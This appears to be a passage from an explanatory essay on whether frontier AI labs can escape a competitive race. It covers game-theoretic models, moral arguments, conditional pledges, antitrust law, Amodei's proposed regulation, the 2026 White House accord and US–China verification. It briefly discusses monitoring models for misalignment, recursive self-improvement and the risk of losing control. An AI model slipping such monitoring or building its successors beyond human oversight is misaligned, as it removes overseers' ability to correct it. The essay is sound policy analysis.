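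The people who predict that someone else will build AGI also profit from that prediction. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, after raising money at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic's annualised revenue has passed $65 billion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. This profit motive is a good reason to check the prediction against other evidence, but it doesn't make the prediction false. People who give up their share of the profits deserve more attention than those who keep it. One is the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

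### How far behind are the others?

Amodei says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Open models, which anyone can download, are further behind, and many of them are Chinese. After OpenAI's pause in August, SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, roughly estimated that equally powerful open models would follow in 6 to 12 months.

If one leading lab stopped for good, another would probably reach the same point within months. If all the leading American labs stopped, the delay would be more like 6 to 12 months. It could well be longer, because followers could no longer learn from new methods and models released by the leaders.

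"About the same time" is therefore a fair description if one lab stops, but a poor one if all the leading labs do. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it for alignment. By that standard, a one-year lag, the top of the estimated range, would be worth having.

Defenders of the labs reply that a lab's staff and capital would move to its rivals and speed them up. This is a strong objection to closing a lab but a much weaker one to slowing it down, because the lab would keep its researchers and could move them to safety work, as Anthropic did.

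The same dispute arises over whether individual employees should stay. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. An employee can answer that somebody less careful would take the job. This may be true, but a careful employee is also harder to replace, so their departure would make the lab both slower and less careful. Which effect matters more depends on the job, so leaving a team that trains larger models is easier to defend than leaving one that decides whether to release them.

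### Does a careful lab make the race safer?

Amodei says that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist. His case doesn't depend on Anthropic doing no harm. His "Race to the Top" aims to lower the risk through recruits, published safety techniques and better-informed public oversight.

There is some evidence that one lab's example can raise standards at others. Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. But examples can also lower standards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, warn that rivals may use Anthropic's retreat from its unconditional promise as an excuse to weaken their own. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

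A careful lab that joins a race also gives the others a new rival to beat. We can estimate the effect with the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, although the paper doesn't report the figures given here. In the two-team case worked through earlier, both teams chose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster was 50%. If a third lab of the same average ability joins and always keeps its safety level at 0.7, the first two cut theirs to about 0.43. The newcomer wins 13% of the races, and the chance of disaster rises to 53%.

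If the newcomer takes every precaution, it wins only 4% of the races, and the chance of disaster stays at about 50%. In this example, a lab can be much more careful than its rivals and still make the world less safe by joining. The model leaves out the race to the top, because teams in the model can't teach each other to be careful or shame each other into trying. That suggests Amodei's case depends less on whether Anthropic wins than on how much it changes the other labs.

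Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, bringing everyone up to them would do little to make up for a faster race.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* raises a related problem for anyone who wants to win. The power that would make superintelligence decisive for its owner would also make it dangerous to its owner. If nobody can control the result, it hardly matters who builds it, and "better us than them" stops being a reason to hurry. Amodei disputes the premise. He believes that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that they can make it very small if they choose well. Much of the dispute over whether a careful lab should race is therefore about how much a builder's care can reduce the danger. The less it can, the less it matters who is in front and the more valuable a delay becomes.

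### Would it be an excuse if it were true?

Even if the forecast is right and rivals would build the same AI just as soon and just as carelessly, that doesn't settle whether the lab that builds it has an excuse.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of defence in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a share of a harm counts even when it is too small to notice.

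This is relevant to labs that each add some risk of their own. In Gan's three-lab model, a lab that nearly stopped would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 61% even if its rivals changed nothing. That difference of about 14 percentage points is not negligible, and the lab is responsible for it even though most of the danger comes from the other two.

The excuse is stronger when a rival would take the lab's place and do exactly the same harm. The lab's share of the harm isn't small, but it makes no difference to the total. Glover allowed that someone who judges acts by their consequences may have no direct objection in such a case. But they must also count side effects, including how one person's conduct affects what others do. The moral question therefore depends on the factual one, because a lab that keeps racing gives its rivals a reason to race.

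Glover also considered a principle he drew from Solzhenitsyn: a lie may come into the world, but not through me. Someone who accepts this principle would refuse to build a dangerous AI even if refusing saved nobody. Glover had doubts about it because it can put a person's own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. It may still be what decides whether an employee resigns.

If Anthropic lowers the total risk, it is doing good, and Amodei doesn't need to argue that someone else would build AGI anyway or to answer Solzhenitsyn. A lab that claims only that it would be replaced has a weaker case, because it has to show that its replacement would be as fast and as dangerous, and that its own example makes no difference.

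### When the forecast makes itself true

Three labs may each be right that the other two would build AGI anyway, and each lab's own work may be part of the reason the others keep going. Critics call this reasoning self-fulfilling, which is true only if the labs would hold back when they expected the others to do the same.

The "someone else will build it" argument holds where racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a lab's best choice there depends on what it expects the others to do. In their worked example, racing is justified only if the leading lab is more than 83% sure that its rival would not follow a slowdown. The labs must also be able to see one another slow down, because otherwise no lab's restraint can change what the others expect.

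"Someone else will build it" can be true of some rivals and not others. OpenAI and Anthropic might each slow down if the other did, while a developer several months behind them raced regardless. The two leaders could then truthfully say that someone else will build it, but not that this forces them to race each other in the meantime.

If racing is the only equilibrium, the charge fails, because each lab would race even if it were sure the others were willing to slow down. Changing the labs' behavior would then require different payoffs, rather than a more hopeful forecast of what the others will do.

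## What would it take for the labs to slow down together?

A joint slowdown requires changing what the labs expect of one another, what they gain by racing, or both. The 2026 proposals differ mainly in whether the companies, one government, or two rival states have to agree.

### A promise that waits for others

A lab can promise to slow down on the condition that every rival on a list makes the same promise. Nobody is bound until the last rival signs. Economists call this an assurance contract.

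In the stag hunt table, a lab must be at least 75% sure its rival will hold back before it does so itself. A conditional pledge helps because a lab can sign it without that confidence. If the rival signs too, the lab gets 4. If the rival doesn't, the pledge never takes effect and the lab gets 3, as it would have anyway.

In the prisoner's dilemma, signing the pledge also looks attractive, but once it takes effect, each lab gains a point by breaking it. The pledge therefore needs inspectors and a penalty larger than that gain.

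The pledge's effect depends largely on which companies are on the list of required signers. If the list includes a company that will never sign, the pledge will never take effect, but if it is too short, a lab that isn't on it can take the lead. A short list may still be worth having. In Gan's three-lab model, if two labs nearly stopped and the third kept its old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40%. If the third lab raced as fast as it could in response, the chance would be about 45%. Both results depend on Gan's assumption that each lab is a separate source of danger.

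In September 2025 the activist Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to ask Demis Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major labs did too. Hassabis came close in an answer at Davos four months later, but he made no commitment. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

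Sam Altman has proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, rather than how fast it develops. On November 30 he called for limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the labs to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. So far this is only a call for an agreement, and it includes no inspector to check that labs comply and no penalty if they don't.

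Labs could still race until they reached a ceiling like this. At the ceiling, being faster would gain them nothing, but the race would start again each time the ceiling rose. The labs would also need a shared measure of how smart a model is, which is hard to devise when models far surpass people at some tasks and trail them at others.

Altman has also described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry has discussed, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one, which needs no agreement, a single firm pulls ahead, "melts everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that AI runs on) and ends the race by winning it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get all the frontier developers to agree on any method.

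### Why rivals can't simply agree

Competition law exists to stop companies from agreeing to compete less. If three labs agreed to develop weaker models than they could, a court might treat them the same way as three factories that agreed to cut production. In September, Altman told his staff that he hoped to coordinate with other labs. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* noted that an industry-wide deal could face antitrust challenges.

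Amodei wrote that month that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. But an American waiver would not protect the labs in Europe. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and Constantin reports that since then its only safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors has been for sustainability.

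Some agreements between rivals are legal. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under which officials weigh the harms and benefits of some joint ventures and shared standards. Gan thinks the law should treat limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but concedes that the model doesn't prove an exemption would be harmless. A competition regulator might worry that a slowdown can also suit the companies that agree to it. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

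Legislation would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

### Rules for American labs

*Pacing the Frontier*, which lab employees signed in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief science officer. Their signatures don't bind their employers, but Schulman said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, which is useful in a stag hunt.

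Amodei's November essay goes further and outlines a law with five principles.

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outsiders roughly an employee's access |
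| Speed limit | A much more capable new model may not help improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Models that cross certain capability thresholds must wait until safety and security have improved to match |

The government could also block a model's release, training, or use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A lab that broke an agreement to slow down would then face a regulator as well as its rivals.

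The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Amodei describes a spectrum that runs from models writing code to filter data to models building their successors without any human involvement or understanding. He proposes a waiting period to draw a line between these two ends, and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. If the rule applied to everyone, a lab would not fall behind by obeying it. But a lab that finished training a month earlier would still come out of the waiting period a month earlier, so the rule would slow the race without removing the reward for being first.

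Lifland supports the idea but thinks 60 to 90 days is too short. In the AI Futures Project's median forecasts, such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The forecasts are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might avoid it by making many small upgrades.

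Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. He also doubts that anyone has settled who should decide whether a model is safe enough to work on its successor. Lifland concedes that disputed judgments are unavoidable, but would still rather have the government decide than the companies.

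Amodei's principles are only an outline, and their prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, but President Trump has resisted new safety rules and can veto a bill.

### The White House accord

The agreement the American labs have signed is much weaker. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results.

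The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. He said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

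In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The deadline for the board committees is less firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

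Gan finds that the accord does not change the incentive to speed up, because each lab still decides how much computing power to use for capability research. Turning the four layers into law, a possibility mentioned in the accord, would make them compulsory but would not limit the labs' speed.

The audits could reduce risk by getting labs to do more or better safety work. In Gan's model, however, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. A common rule on research speed would reduce risk far more. If every lab spent a quarter of its computing power on safety, adding the rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 54% to 4%. Gan doesn't model the audits themselves, so these figures leave out the benefit of an auditor catching a dangerous model in time. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish audit results,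 so a lab can't count on the audits to find out whether its rivals are holding back.

In Gan's model, the labs could also slow down without a speed limit. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them too. The model also covers only the danger of losing control, so it leaves out the harm people could do with powerful published methods.

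### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. A company with billions in revenue can pay for audits and licensed testers more easily than a newcomer can.

Gan's results make this objection harder to dismiss. In the model, two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four labs, those figures rise to 95% and 81%. Keeping newcomers out would therefore make the race safer as well as more profitable for the labs already in it, so a rule that improves safety may still be motivated by self-interest.

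The objection is weaker against speed limits. A waiting period applies only to companies that have a frontier model, and it gives companies behind them time to catch up. If the leading labs wanted only to protect their position, a law with audits and no speed limit would serve them better.

### Agreements with China

An American law would not bind Chinese labs, and the two governments have so far agreed on very little. Amodei applauds the White House for taking steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit AI development or provide for inspections, though it might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Straits Times reported that Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety.

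The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is more ambitious. It describes an international effort to pace frontier AI development that comes before any serious domestic regulation. The group has since become less firm about that order. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say it may be good to start with American rules and extend them abroad later. They argue that slowing American labs would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

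Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used in training, track AI chips, and check how they are used. The coalition would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. The researchers admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

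Whether two governments would keep a deal depends on what each fears most. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, which assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a state pauses only if it fears catastrophe enough. In a case called subversion, the leading state pauses out of caution, but the trailing state races on because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. A treaty wouldn't help in that case unless it changed the trailing state's payoffs.

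Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing as fear of losing control spreads. Their evidence includes a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. The poll is little evidence of what the Chinese government believes. Two of the seven researchers also list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

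### What inspectors could check

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and much of what is missing is verification. Computing sites are the easiest to verify. A site that trains frontier models fills enormous buildings and can use as much electricity as a city, so another country can spot it in satellite images. Few companies make the most advanced chips, which makes the chips easier for inspectors to count. A large training run keeps thousands of those chips busy for weeks, and equipment at the site could record that activity.

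It is harder to tell what the chips are for, since a lab uses the same ones to serve customers, do safety research and train stronger models. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research. Enforcing them would require access to a company's records as well as its buildings.

Research ideas are the hardest thing to inspect. A few small experiments may produce a better training method, which lets a lab do more with the chips it already has. Inspectors would have to keep lowering a cap on computing power to make up for such discoveries. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips, but that means monitoring what scientists work on.

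A cap must also be strict to make much difference. In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50% to 25% of computing power lengthens the takeoff period by only about four months, because the labs keep adding chips. But a stricter cap also allows a smaller hidden project to overtake everyone who obeys it.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei and the AI Futures Project agree on a lot. Lifland backs the first three of Amodei's principles, and both want the government to be able to block dangerous models. They disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs.

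The US might be able to take the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for without losing its lead over China, especially if it keeps restricting China's access to advanced chips, as he also wants. His plan includes coordination with China, but Lifland reads him as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough to make the risk very small, though Lifland concedes that Amodei "doesn't explicitly say this".

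The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small will take many years, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States will probably need a deal with China. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

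In Gan's model, a common rule that can add only 12 months leaves most of the danger in place, which supports the longer estimate. But the model's main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, so it can't settle that group's disagreement with Amodei. Amodei hasn't shown that a year or two is enough, either. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

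Whether pausing first would help depends on how China would respond. If China would stop as long as America did, a visible pause would be good evidence of American intentions. If China would subvert the pause, pausing would give it time to catch up, which is partly why Amodei rejects the idea. The AI Futures Project limits that risk by planning to resume if the pause fails, so the time China gained would depend on how quickly the United States could tell that it had failed.

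### The case against any slowdown

Some people think a slowdown is a mistake however the labs arrange it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). The point about China applies only if America stops alone, so a treaty that inspectors could enforce would answer it. The other two points would still apply to a treaty, which would need a large bureaucracy to work.

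Lorica thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are low and would rather use existing laws to govern AI in each industry. Anyone who shares that estimate would conclude that the labs aren't in a trap, because slowing down would reduce little danger.

Delay also has a serious downside, even for those who fear AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a slowdown of many years would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented, so it would have to avert a correspondingly large risk to be justified. A pause of a few months would need much less justification, but the AI Futures Project thinks it would also achieve much less.
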